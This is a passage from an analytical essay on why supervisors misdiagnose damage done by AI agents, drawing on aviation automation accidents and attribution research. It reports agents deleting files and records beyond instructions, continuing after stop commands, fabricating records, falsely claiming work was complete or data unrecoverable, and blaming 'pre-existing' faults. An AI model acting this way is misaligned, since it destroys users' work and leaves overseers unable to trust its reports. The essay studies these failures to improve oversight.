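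In the easiest event, an aircraft turned sharply to join the radio beam that leads to the runway and flew straight through it. Of the pilots asked about this event, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. Only 21% did so for an aircraft that missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent. The figures for the other three events were 49%, 48% and 29%. Among the 178 pilots whose answers were usable, flying experience made no detectable difference. Most gave no more than two explanations for an event, although they were asked for as many as possible.

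Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot who approached the beam too fast and too steeply by hand would overshoot it too. The two events that about half the pilots could explain involved automation rules with no clear counterpart in manual flight, and the missed descent depended on calculations that the computer didn't show. So people may explain a machine's failures best when they could have made the same mistake themselves. If this also applies to AI agents, a supervisor should find it easy to explain a forgotten file, but hard to explain a script that follows links and empties folders elsewhere.

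Rankin, Woltjer and Field's *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* models what happens after the surprise. In this model, a frame is a person's current understanding of a situation. People use it to judge what to expect next and which signs matter, and they keep fitting new observations into it. They may overlook signs that don't fit until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore and they are surprised. Then they have to re-frame, which means finding another account that fits what they have seen.

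In this model, a pilot can miss a sign without trusting the machine too much. Even a pilot who is watching carefully can dismiss a reading because it makes no sense in the current frame. The new frame adopted after a surprise can also be wrong. spikelab first blamed a careless command, until a commit's timestamp pointed to a better explanation. Rankin and colleagues want researchers to study what helps or obstructs the search for a correct new frame, and want pilots to train for it.

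### Interflug at Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people aboard. The runway wasn't clear, so the controller told the crew to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb. The pilots selected the autopilot's go-around mode, and the plane began an ordinary climb. Within a minute, the captain felt the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot.

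It didn't. Two parts of the tail control the angle of an airliner's nose: the elevators, which the column moves, and the much larger stabiliser they are attached to. The captain was using the elevators to push the nose down while the autopilot was using the stabiliser to raise it. The harder the captain pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser. The autopilot finally disconnected when the aircraft reached its target altitude, and the crew didn't notice that either.

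With the engines near full power, the aircraft then climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived. It did this four times in about six minutes. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* (2012), an entry that users compiled from unofficial sources, reports that the nose reached 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots during the first climb. The pilots regained control after reducing power and changing the stabiliser's setting, apparently by accident. Everyone survived.

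When the crew pushed the control column forward, they could feel it resist and see the nose rise. Warnings were sounding and lights were on. But someone who believes the autopilot is off won't blame it when the nose rises against the controls, and would be much more likely to suspect a jammed elevator or a damaged tail. German investigators found no technical fault and concluded that the pilots had not understood how go-around mode worked.

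The incident became even more misleading once the autopilot had disconnected. A pilot who looked at the indicator would have correctly read that the autopilot was off, but the stabiliser was still where the autopilot had left it. Similarly, a supervisor may find that an agent isn't running now, but it could still have caused the damage an hour ago.

Lapsed attention can at least partly explain the missed warnings. It is a much weaker explanation for the six minutes, when the two pilots were frightened and presumably giving the aircraft their full attention.

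### Lion Air 610, 2018

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had a new automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and no one had told Lion Air's pilots about it.

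The sensor on the captain's side was reading about 21 degrees too high. As soon as the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the nose began to go down by itself. The captain brought it back up with a switch on the column, and a few seconds later it went down again. This happened more than 20 times before the captain handed over the controls. The first officer corrected the nose-down movement less strongly, and the aircraft dived.

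The pilots reasonably inferred from the first symptoms that some instruments were wrong, and they looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The instrument panel had no indicator for MCAS. They could see the wheel beside their seats turn as the stabiliser moved, but on a 737 this wheel often turns by itself, because an older system makes small adjustments during manual flight.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain later reported that the older adjustment system had been running in the wrong direction, and suspected that disagreeing airspeed readings were the cause. This diagnosis was close, since Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of that system, but it did not identify the faulty sensor. The engineers who read the crew's entries in the maintenance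 log worked on the speed and altitude instruments and an electrical connector, and the aircraft flew the next morning with the sensor still in place.

The first crew had found a remedy without finding the cause, much as Razumovskiy did with the instruction to stop work whenever a Git stash appeared. That instruction stayed in place, but the captain's remedy protected only that one flight.

The pilots of flight 610 noticed every movement of the nose and fought it until the end, so complacency explains almost nothing here. They couldn't name the system responsible because their picture of the aircraft didn't include it. The two Mac users who got an unexplained request to install Git were in a harmless version of this situation, since neither had thought that Claude's desktop app might be calling other programs.

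### What each explanation predicts

A single case rarely shows which explanation applies, because someone who has stopped checking a machine will soon have an outdated picture of it too. Across many cases, lapsed attention and a wrong picture should produce different patterns. *Models of Automation Surprise* identifies three contrasts between Parasuraman and Manzey's model and Rankin and colleagues' model, and tests them on a survey of Dutch airline pilots.

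If lapsed attention is the main problem, we would expect people to trust the automation much less after a surprise. An alarm or a colleague would often have to alert them, because they weren't paying attention, and the underlying cause would usually be too much trust. If the main problem is a wrong picture of the automation, trust may hardly change, because people can correct the picture instead. They would usually notice the problem themselves once the automation's behavior differed enough from what they expected, and the cause would more often be something they didn't know about the automation.

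For AI agents, a sharper test would be to show supervisors the trace after they have named a cause. Supervisors who simply hadn't looked should correct the mistake quickly, because the trace shows the deletion. A supervisor with a wrong picture might read the same script, see that it deletes only paths beginning with the mirror's name, and blame Windows more confidently than before.

The timing should differ as well. If lapsed attention is the cause, misdiagnoses should be more common after a long run of good jobs, whatever the job. Misdiagnoses caused by a wrong picture of the machine should cluster around mechanisms the supervisor doesn't know, such as junctions or a shared Git index, even on the agent's first day. A reminder to check would help a supervisor whose attention has lapsed, but one with a wrong picture still couldn't interpret what they saw.

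### Where an agent differs from an autopilot

Both explanations come from work on machines with a fixed set of modes. A 737 has many modes, but a manual can describe them all, and the system responds the same way whenever it gets the same inputs in the same mode. A pilot who learns from a surprise can therefore permanently fill a gap in their knowledge. An agent's model writes new commands for each job and may choose different ones for the same request. The agent wrote the script that deleted the 48,000 files that same day, so the developer could not have learned beforehand what it would do.

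A supervisor's picture of an agent has to be different. It can include general tendencies, such as writing a replacement when an existing script doesn't work, and facts about what the agent can access. The facts about access are more reliable than any prediction of its next command. The developer couldn't have predicted the script, but could have known that the mirror contained links to live files and that nothing stopped the agent from following them.

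Something like a mode error is still possible, because the harness does have a fixed list of settings. A supervisor may believe the agent has to ask before running commands, even though they turned that requirement off last week. If files then disappear without a request for approval, the supervisor has what looks like good evidence that the agent wasn't responsible.

The biggest difference may be how soon people notice the problem. When an aircraft misses its descent, the crew can see it within minutes, but a folder can stay empty for weeks before anybody opens it. By then, the supervisor has forgotten which jobs the agent was doing, and other people and programs have changed the same files, so there are many more possible causes than in the cockpit.

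Supervisors have one advantage over pilots because they can ask the agent Wiener's second question and get an answer in plain language, though the answer helps only if it is true.

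## The explanation from habits of assigning cause

Supervisors may name the wrong cause even when they have the evidence and understand the machine well enough to interpret it. Psychologists who study attribution, the judgement that a person, machine or circumstance caused an outcome, have found several habits that could lead to this mistake. People favour a cause that stands out, the last thing that happened before the damage, or an answer that suits what they already think of themselves. In the hypothetical version of the 48,000-file story, the developer could have had the script and its log, understood junctions, and still have said "I must have clicked something".

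### The visible cause and the latest one

Nurses in a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot sometimes saw it do things they couldn't explain, and they blamed co-workers for having disturbed it. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes the case in its review of earlier research. The nurses may sometimes have been right, but a colleague walking past is much easier to notice than a fault in a robot's navigation.

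People also tend to rate later events in a chain as more causal than earlier ones, according to experiments reviewed in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In one experiment, this tendency almost disappeared when the person who acted earlier had broken a rule and the person who acted later had not.

The effect of this habit should depend on when the supervisor discovers the damage. If files vanish while the agent is running, the agent's command is the latest event, so the habit leads to the right answer. If the supervisor opens the folder three weeks later, the latest event may be a system update or their own tidying the day before. The two Mac users who got the Git prompt both suspected a recent update.

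A related habit is correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. A supervisor with this bias might call a model careless when the harness had deleted the record of the model's earlier work.

Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may come from incomplete information. A person's behaviour is often easier to see than the pressures on them, so an observer who blames their character may be making the best guess available. But Hsiung and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which the bias persisted when participants had equally clear information about the behaviour and the situation. That result supports the explanation from habit. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI agent.

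### Self-serving bias and self-blame

Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for successes and deny responsibility for failures. Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, tested whether people do this with computers. They assigned 80 people to eight equal groups, varying whether the computer's "personality" resembled the user's, how much control the user had, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

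After a bad outcome, people working with a dissimilar computer were more likely to blame it, while those working with a similar computer were more likely to blame themselves. After a good outcome, people gave a similar computer more of the credit. People with more control over the outcome tended to attribute it to themselves, whether good or bad.

In an experiment reported in *Who Should I Blame*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot any less.

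These two experiments suggest opposite predictions for someone supervising an AI agent. The supervisor writes the instructions, sets the permissions and can stop the work, and in Moon and Nass's experiment that sort of control led people to blame themselves. But the agent chooses its own commands and works unattended, and Kim and Hinds found that such autonomy led people to blame the machine. Perhaps whom supervisors blame depends on whether they are thinking about their own control or the agent's autonomy. spikelab had set up the hooks and sessions, but first suspected a careless command.

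Later experiments give mixed support for self-serving bias. Hsiung and colleagues cite a 2014 computer game in which a player and a machine steered a ball together. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won. But Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) didn't clearly find the same pattern in *Do We Blame it on the Machine*. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate, then randomly told each student that they had ranked first or 68th out of 74 players.

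The result did not significantly affect how much the students attributed it to the app or to themselves, although the effect on attribution to themselves was close to significant (p = 0.06). With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also measured attribution to the app by asking whether it "deliberately acted in the given way", but a student could blame the app for a bad route without thinking it chose that route deliberately.

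Hsiung and colleagues had 55 participants balance and carry a weighted box with a human partner. Participants who encountered no surprising event tended to blame themselves for a poor result. Those who did encounter one showed no clear preference for blaming themselves, the partner or the event. The researchers had expected people to blame the partner.

Even where self-serving bias is real, it doesn't obviously explain why supervisors misdiagnose problems their agents caused. If an agent deleted the files, a supervisor who wants to avoid responsibility can blame the agent and be correct. The bias should make supervisors more likely to blame an agent falsely and less likely to miss cases where it is at fault. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) links greater autonomy in a software agent to more of the bias, so the effect might be stronger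 with today's agents.

The bias could still produce a misdiagnosis when blaming the agent would embarrass the supervisor. Someone who gave an agent full access and went off to play chess can't say "the agent deleted my files" without inviting the question of who let it. A failed disk raises no such question, and neither does a fault that was there before the job began. If supervisors are protecting their self-image, they should therefore prefer these causes to the agent, and prefer them most strongly when they had been careless. That's a testable prediction, but I know of no data on it. (An employer may also have reasons to blame its staff, but that is a matter of incentives.)

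People may also find self-blame appealing. If the damage was their own mistake, they can be more careful next time, whereas they may have no idea how to prevent the next software fault.

### Which step deserves the blame

A program learning to play chess may get only the result of each game as feedback, and has to work out which of its moves helped. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The program can play thousands of games and compare them, but someone supervising an AI agent usually has one bad result and several steps that might have caused it.

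Suppose an agent prepares a shop's sales report every Friday. It downloads the week's sales, removes duplicate rows, and puts the rest into a template that the supervisor wrote. One Friday the total is too low because the agent has been treating two purchases as duplicates whenever the same customer buys the same item twice in a day. Customers do this only in weeks with a special offer, which come up at random about one week in four.

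The supervisor edited the template that morning, so they suspect it and rewrite a formula. The following Friday the total is correct, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. But even without the rewrite, there was a 75% chance of a correct total that week and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of correct totals three weeks in a row. After three good weeks, the supervisor may be so sure of the repair that they treat the next low total as a new problem.

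The supervisor could have found the cause by comparing the rows before and after the agent removed duplicates. If 412 rows went in and only 3 were true duplicates, 409 should have come out. If only 397 did, the agent had removed 12 real sales. Both files were on the supervisor's computer, and comparing them takes only a spreadsheet formula. The supervisor went wrong by suspecting the most recent change first and accepting the next good result as proof.

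### The naval game

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem in a naval strategy game. They recruited 30 people who played video games and analysed the results of 26, excluding three who had played six identical games and one who had used the interface incorrectly.

Each of the remaining players played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, they had 30 seconds to decide how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. An AI adviser called DefenseAI recommended how many to use for defence, and another called OffenseAI recommended how many to use for the attack. The players could follow or ignore either one. Their score was based on the damage they did to the enemy's carrier and the damage their own suffered.

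An aircraft could stay active for only two minutes after launch, so sending them all at once was risky. Players tended to score best when they waited to defend and then launched a few aircraft at a time. DefenseAI instead recommended sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score. So a player who followed DefenseAI and lost had good reason to change the timing of the defence.

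Many players changed the timing of the attack instead. Among players who kept the same defensive strategy from one game to the next, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad score, but were more likely to keep their timing after a good one. The previous game's result affected how often players changed their timing (p = 0.002), and the pattern held when the researchers included players who had made moderate changes to their defence. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, so the players who switched to attacking late were overruling the adviser whose advice mattered less.

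Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), though smaller wins and losses made no reliable difference. This caution was often a mistake, because many players would have scored better by taking more risk and holding back their defence.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, so the players delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve and did not change their defensive strategy.

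I think that suggestion partly weakens the conclusion. A player who blames a weak defence is right that the problem was in the defence, and mistaken only about what was wrong with it. Changing the timing of the attack doesn't prove that the player blamed the attack. Some losses may also have had little to do with the player's choices, because the researchers made the enemy stronger in some games than in others.

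The players' answers could help to settle this. After each game, the researchers asked whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they haven't yet analysed the responses. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, but didn't prove that no better strategy exists.

The sample is small, and the game differs from ordinary work with an agent because the advisers only gave advice. The player made every decision and knew what both advisers had recommended, so nobody had to discover that an AI had done something. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people choose among several known suspects than about whether they would suspect an agent at all. In the sales example, it corresponds to a supervisor who knows every step but fixes the wrong one.

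### Readers who know what happened

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people readily blamed an AI. Fifty people read a story in which a user named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly". He says nothing about breaking the law, and the AI decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause of the losses and Brown at 42.2. For blame, they rated the AI at 78.4 and Brown at 45.

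The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, with new readers for each version:

| What happens in the story | AI as a cause | User as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |

In the first row, readers rated the user higher even though the AI acted later, so they weren't simply choosing the latest event. Carro and Lagnado think readers saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, readers rated the human as the greater cause whether or not the AI had specified the crime.

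Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, readers rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69, although the model had directed the tool step by step. A user who blames the harness for running a command that the model wrote may be making a similar judgement. Readers' rating of the user fell to 25, about half what it was when the AI was a single system. Readers could rate each party as highly as they liked, so adding a second machine part didn't have to lower the user's rating.

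Other researchers have found that people readily blame machines. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) studied how 321 people judged decisions shared by a human and an AI. The study compared people involved in the decisions with observers, and good outcomes with bad ones. Overall, participants were more likely to assign the AI greater responsibility. According to NC State, participants in an experiment by Furlough and colleagues usually blamed a robot if they had learned that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. But Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI about equally, and a farming scenario in which they blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision.

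So people don't seem generally reluctant to blame AI, at least when they know it acted. This weakens any version of the habit explanation in which supervisors don't think of software as a cause of damage. Even the Reddit commenters who criticised the developer over the 48,000 files accepted that the agent had deleted them.

But these experiments can't show whether a supervisor would find the cause without help. The first sentence of Carro and Lagnado's story says "Investigations confirmed" that the AI had hacked the accounts, which a supervisor might spend a week trying to find out. Readers then rate a short list of suspects that doesn't include a failing disk or a bug in Windows. They also have no personal stake in who is blamed, because they didn't give Brown's AI its instructions and haven't lost any money.

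A better test would use a real incident and supervisors who had run the agent themselves. One group would be told what the agent did, and the other would have to work it out from the files and the trace. Both would then name the cause in their own words. If the second group read the relevant command and still blamed an old fault or themselves, that would be good evidence for the explanation from habit.

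### Blaming the prompt

Even people who can see exactly what an AI did may blame the person using it. Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, the chatbot recommends that a user planning a holiday in Hawaii stay at a hotel inside a volcano and meet flying dogs.

In every scenario, some participants found fault with the human. They often said the user should have understood the chatbot's limits, or asked why the user kept arguing with it instead of leaving. Some blamed the developers. More experienced users frequently blamed poor prompting, and one complained that the person "did not give clear parameters" for what they wanted. In the experiment in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants also blamed human error, such as unclear input, in about 12% of their reactions to a chatbot's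 factual error.

Banks's interviews don't establish how common this is. The sample was small, one researcher interpreted the answers, and the participants knew the conversations were invented. They were also judging somebody else, and people who criticise another user's prompt may be more forgiving of their own, as self-serving bias would predict.

But if experienced users do apply the same standard to themselves, they may be especially prone to self-blame. Someone who believes that good prompts produce good results will respond to a bad result by rereading the prompt, and will nearly always find a flaw, because almost any instruction could have been clearer. The developer who lost 48,000 files, for example, had told the agent to leave the originals alone but, as far as we know, hadn't told it not to follow junctions while deleting the mirror.

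A clearer prompt might well have prevented the deletion, so under the counterfactual test the prompt can count as a cause, along with the agent's script. The supervisor is mistaken only if they conclude that the agent did what they asked and that the wording was the only problem. They may then add a sentence about junctions to the prompt and leave the agent free to delete live files in some other way.

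## The explanation from false or missing information

A supervisor who pays attention, understands the machine and doesn't favor causes that are convenient to blame can still misdiagnose a problem if the agent's account of events is false or leaves out the part that mattered. Suppose the agent that deleted the 48,218 files had written, "The mirror is rebuilt and the originals are untouched. Git is missing some objects, probably from earlier damage." A developer who believed this and set about repairing old corruption would have been reasoning sensibly.

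An agent's self-report is its own account of what it did and why something went wrong. Supervisors rely on self-reports so they don't have to follow every step themselves, which is also why they use agents. That reliance is hard to criticise when the reports are usually right, but it starts to look like complacency when a check would take only seconds.

If false information is the main problem, an accurate report should be enough to correct most supervisors' diagnoses. They wouldn't need to learn about junctions or their own biases.

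### Reports that the work is finished

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a developer asked a coding agent to confirm, item by item, that "task 211" was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. The developer found the fault at once, but someone who first saw the error a month later would have had good reason to suspect a more recent change.

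A model writes a closing summary as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before. "Everything works" fits well at the end of a long job, and the model can write it without checking the files. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may make this worse, because it is easier to reward an agent for code that passes tests than for honest reporting.

The study used 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 by developers who had made their logs public. A language model processed each session and proposed a total of 29,896 breakdowns that developers had visibly corrected or objected to. The same model then reviewed these and rejected nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

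In 22.58% of the contested breakdowns, or about 3,640 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

The share of misreports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as breakdowns of all kinds became rarer. This growth may partly reflect a shift toward agents that run from the command line, rather than worse reports from agents. Misreports made up 26.66% of the episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% of those with agents built into code editors, and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. If command-line agents went from 10% of all episodes to 60%, the overall share of misreports would rise from 21.0% to 24.1% without any change in either kind of agent. When Tang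 and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, both shares drifted upward, but neither trend was statistically significant.

In about 90% of all the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust, and the researchers found just 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse. So the contested misreports probably concerned unfinished or faulty work much more often than hidden damage.

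The study's 3,640 episodes are good evidence that agents make false reports. But the study includes a false report only if the developer challenged it, so it omits reports that misled someone permanently. Mittal and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts has the same limitation.

Incomplete records can mislead in the other direction. In 36% of the rejected candidates, the language model had flagged an agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the recorded chat. A supervisor who reads a partial log could easily make the same mistake.

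### The deleted records at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the story from a report in Fortune. Lemkin had written the main restrictions in capital letters, and for eight days the agent did well enough. On the ninth, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 records of invented people. When Lemkin asked whether the deleted data was recoverable, the agent incorrectly said it wasn't.

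Lemkin knew that the agent had deleted the records, so he didn't misdiagnose the deletion. But a supervisor who accepted the agent's answer would have wrongly believed that the data was permanently lost because there was no usable backup. They might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that they could have restored the same day.

The invented records could also have misled someone. A person who opened the database without knowing about the deletion would have found it full. If they looked for a particular executive and found nothing, they might have concluded that nobody had ever entered that person. Huang attributes a motive to the agent by writing that it created the records "to cover the damage", but they would have hidden the loss whatever the reason for them.

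The founder who doubted their own memory because an agent kept denying that it had deleted files is a closer match to this explanation.

### Blaming a fault that was already there

An agent can also report a false cause for a problem. Programmers often ask an agent to run a project's automated tests after it has changed the code. Many projects already have a few failing tests, so an agent that sees failures in code it didn't mean to change may call them "pre-existing". It can say this without having run the tests on the old version, and quite often it will be right.

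Suppose three of a project's 200 tests failed before the agent started, and five fail afterwards, including the original three. The agent reports all five as pre-existing. A supervisor who picks one of the five at random and looks into its history has a 60% chance of finding an old fault and feeling reassured. Even if they pick two, there is a 30% chance that both are old. Running all 200 tests on the earlier version would expose the two new failures.

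It is unclear how often agents wrongly say that faults they caused were already there, and the evidence is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues put 11.56% of episodes in a broader category, where the agent misread the technical situation, but they don't separate false claims about old faults from other wrong diagnoses. The most common reason they assigned was that the agent had settled on a plausible explanation before gathering enough information.

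In one of these episodes, a website wouldn't build on the hosting service Netlify, and the error message named source files. The agent replied that those files no longer existed in the project and blamed out-of-date settings at Netlify. Because of this answer, the developer set about clearing caches and creating placeholder files, but running the build again gave errors in the same files. The agent clearly sent the developer after the wrong cause, but nothing in the episode shows that the agent had written the faulty lines.

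Claude made a similar mistake when it blamed SilentKnight for a Git prompt that the Claude desktop app had triggered on Greg's Mac. Greg had asked one part of a product to explain the behaviour of another, and he got a confident, wrong answer that matched what he already suspected.

### Words the user never wrote

A model receives a chat as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part. In *Critical Bug in Claude AI*, sixhobbits describes Claude giving itself an instruction and then treating it as something the user had said, and complains that people blame this on hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts) or on overly broad permissions.

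sixhobbits is right that this is a different kind of fault. An agent with narrow permissions could still confuse its own words with the user's. But permissions determine how much harm the confusion can do, so they remain an enabling condition when the invented instruction is to delete something.

The fault could lie in the harness, which might have put the user's marker on the model's words, or in the model, which might have lost track of correct markers. Someone with the complete text could tell which by checking how the harness had labelled the message.

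A report such as "I've removed the old drafts, as you asked" can mislead the supervisor. Few people remember everything they typed in a long session, and someone who already tends to blame their own prompts may well accept that they asked for it. Searching their own messages would normally settle the matter, but if the harness had mislabelled the instruction as the user's, the search would find it under their name and support the wrong diagnosis.

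This extrapolates from sixhobbits's post, which describes an agent's mistake about who said something. Because sixhobbits noticed the mistake, the post is not an example of a supervisor believing it.

### Causes outside the conversation

A supervisor can read a whole session, find no false statement in it, and still not see what caused the agent's action. Many agents store notes for later sessions. Suppose an agent learns in March that a folder called "archive" holds only duplicates, and saves a note that the folder is safe to clear. In June, someone moves the company's signed contracts there. In July, the supervisor asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the contracts. The supervisor reads July's messages, which don't include the note, and concludes that the request was carelessly worded.

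The note was true when the agent wrote it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that update their own memory, tools or procedures, argues that this is a general problem. Information that was harmless in one setting can do harm when an agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority, for example by treating an observation as a standing rule. A person who inspects only the original event or only the final action can miss the change in between.

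They also point out that stopping one bad action doesn't show that its cause is gone. If the supervisor restores the contracts and rewrites the prompt, the note is still there. The next request to tidy up could cause another loss, which the supervisor would probably treat as a separate accident.

A document that the agent looks up can have the same effect. An outdated page on a company's internal website might list folders as safe to delete, and the supervisor may not know that the agent opened it. The complete trace should show that it did, but the agent's summary may not.

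Sometimes an agent causes a problem because it has lost information from its memory. Huang describes a Meta researcher named Yue, who gave an agent, OpenClaw, access to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone, until she shut the program down manually. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction.

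Yue could see what was deleting her email. The likely mistake in a case like this is to conclude that the agent read the instruction and ignored it. A supervisor who believed that might repeat the instruction more forcefully next time, and the memory system could drop it again. (The lost instruction doesn't explain why the later stop commands failed, so there may have been more than one fault.)

Records can also name the wrong actor, because an agent usually works through its supervisor's accounts. Git labels each commit with the name configured on the computer, and a shared drive may record that "Maria" deleted a folder when her agent did it. A colleague who finds the entry will ask Maria about it. If the deletion was three weeks ago and she was reorganising her files at the time, she may assume she deleted the folder herself.

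Both would be reasoning properly from the log, which correctly identifies the account. Maria is hypothetical, and the argument rests on how accounts work, not on a documented case. Two incidents are fairly similar. The Mac's log identified Claude's app only by a process number, and the commit that dropped spikelab's 876 files had a message describing it as routine cleaning.

A record of approvals can also be misleading. Huang imagines one that lists a user's 47 approvals but not where they were leading. Anyone reading it after a disaster would see that a human had agreed to every step, and might conclude that the human had chosen the result.

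### Why an agent's explanation may be a reconstruction

A supervisor who suspects that something is missing can ask the agent, "Why did you delete these files?" The model then writes a new answer, based largely on the text in its context. If that text includes the deletion command and its output, the model can describe what happened quite reliably. But when it explains why it chose that command, it may have little more evidence than anyone else reading the same text.

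Direct evidence of this gap comes from a much simpler task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

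The model added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described, though the described method also works. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to do addition separately. An agent has likewise learned from many accounts of how programmers lose files, so it can give a believable explanation for almost any deletion.

An experiment with one sum doesn't show how often agents explain their commands wrongly. Unlike the model in the experiment, an agent may have written out a plan before acting, and it can reread that plan. But the plan may also leave things out. If the harness has replaced the early part of the session with a summary, the agent may no longer have even the commands, and may describe what it would normally have done instead.

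An agent's explanation is most useful when it names a step that somebody can check. Anyone can check "My script followed the junctions" by reading the script, but "I misunderstood your instruction" is much harder to test. Razumovskiy's timeline of the vanished changes in Cursor falls between these, because Cursor's own agent compiled it and it can be no more accurate than the log the agent worked from.

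### When the agent admits the damage

Agents don't always hide or misdescribe the damage they do. In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes on constitutional law. "While I was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes," he wrote in a post that PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces. His current syllabus was gone too.

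According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude admitted the deletion before Baude had noticed it. It identified the missing files, explained that it had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox. He could, and he got everything back. (Translations of the message differ on whether Claude called the files unrecoverable or only not yet restored, so it's unclear whether it repeated the Replit agent's mistake.)

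Without the agent's admission, Baude might have thought that he had moved the files himself or that Dropbox had failed to sync them. The agent in the case of the 48,000 files also admitted fault ("I broke something"), and another told buildersitch that it had caused the loss of the project's history. These cases show that an agent's report can prevent a misdiagnosis as well as produce one.

These cases don't show how often agents admit their mistakes, because an agent's admission makes a good news story, while a deletion the agent doesn't mention may never be reported. The sessions studied by Tang and colleagues don't show it either. Agents corrected themselves in only about 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution, but the study may have left out cases where an agent promptly admitted its mistake, since the developer might then have had nothing to object to.

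The admission also reveals less about the cause than it seems to. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude as writing, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." But Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files. The cause could have been a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than he intended. A person apologising for any of these might call it carelessness, but each needs a different fix.

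Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's entire personal folder during a backup and attributed the deletion to a typo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. That explanation is specific but may be wrong. The outlet itself says the agent mistook the folder for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an error. If so, the agent may have typed the command it intended but been wrong about what the folder was. A supervisor who checked commands for typos wouldn't catch that mistake.

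An admission is good evidence that the agent did the damage only if agents seldom admit to things they didn't do. That may depend on who raises the subject. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so an agent may apologise when a supervisor accuses it, whether or not it was responsible. Suppose that, before hearing from the agent, a supervisor thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not cause the damage:

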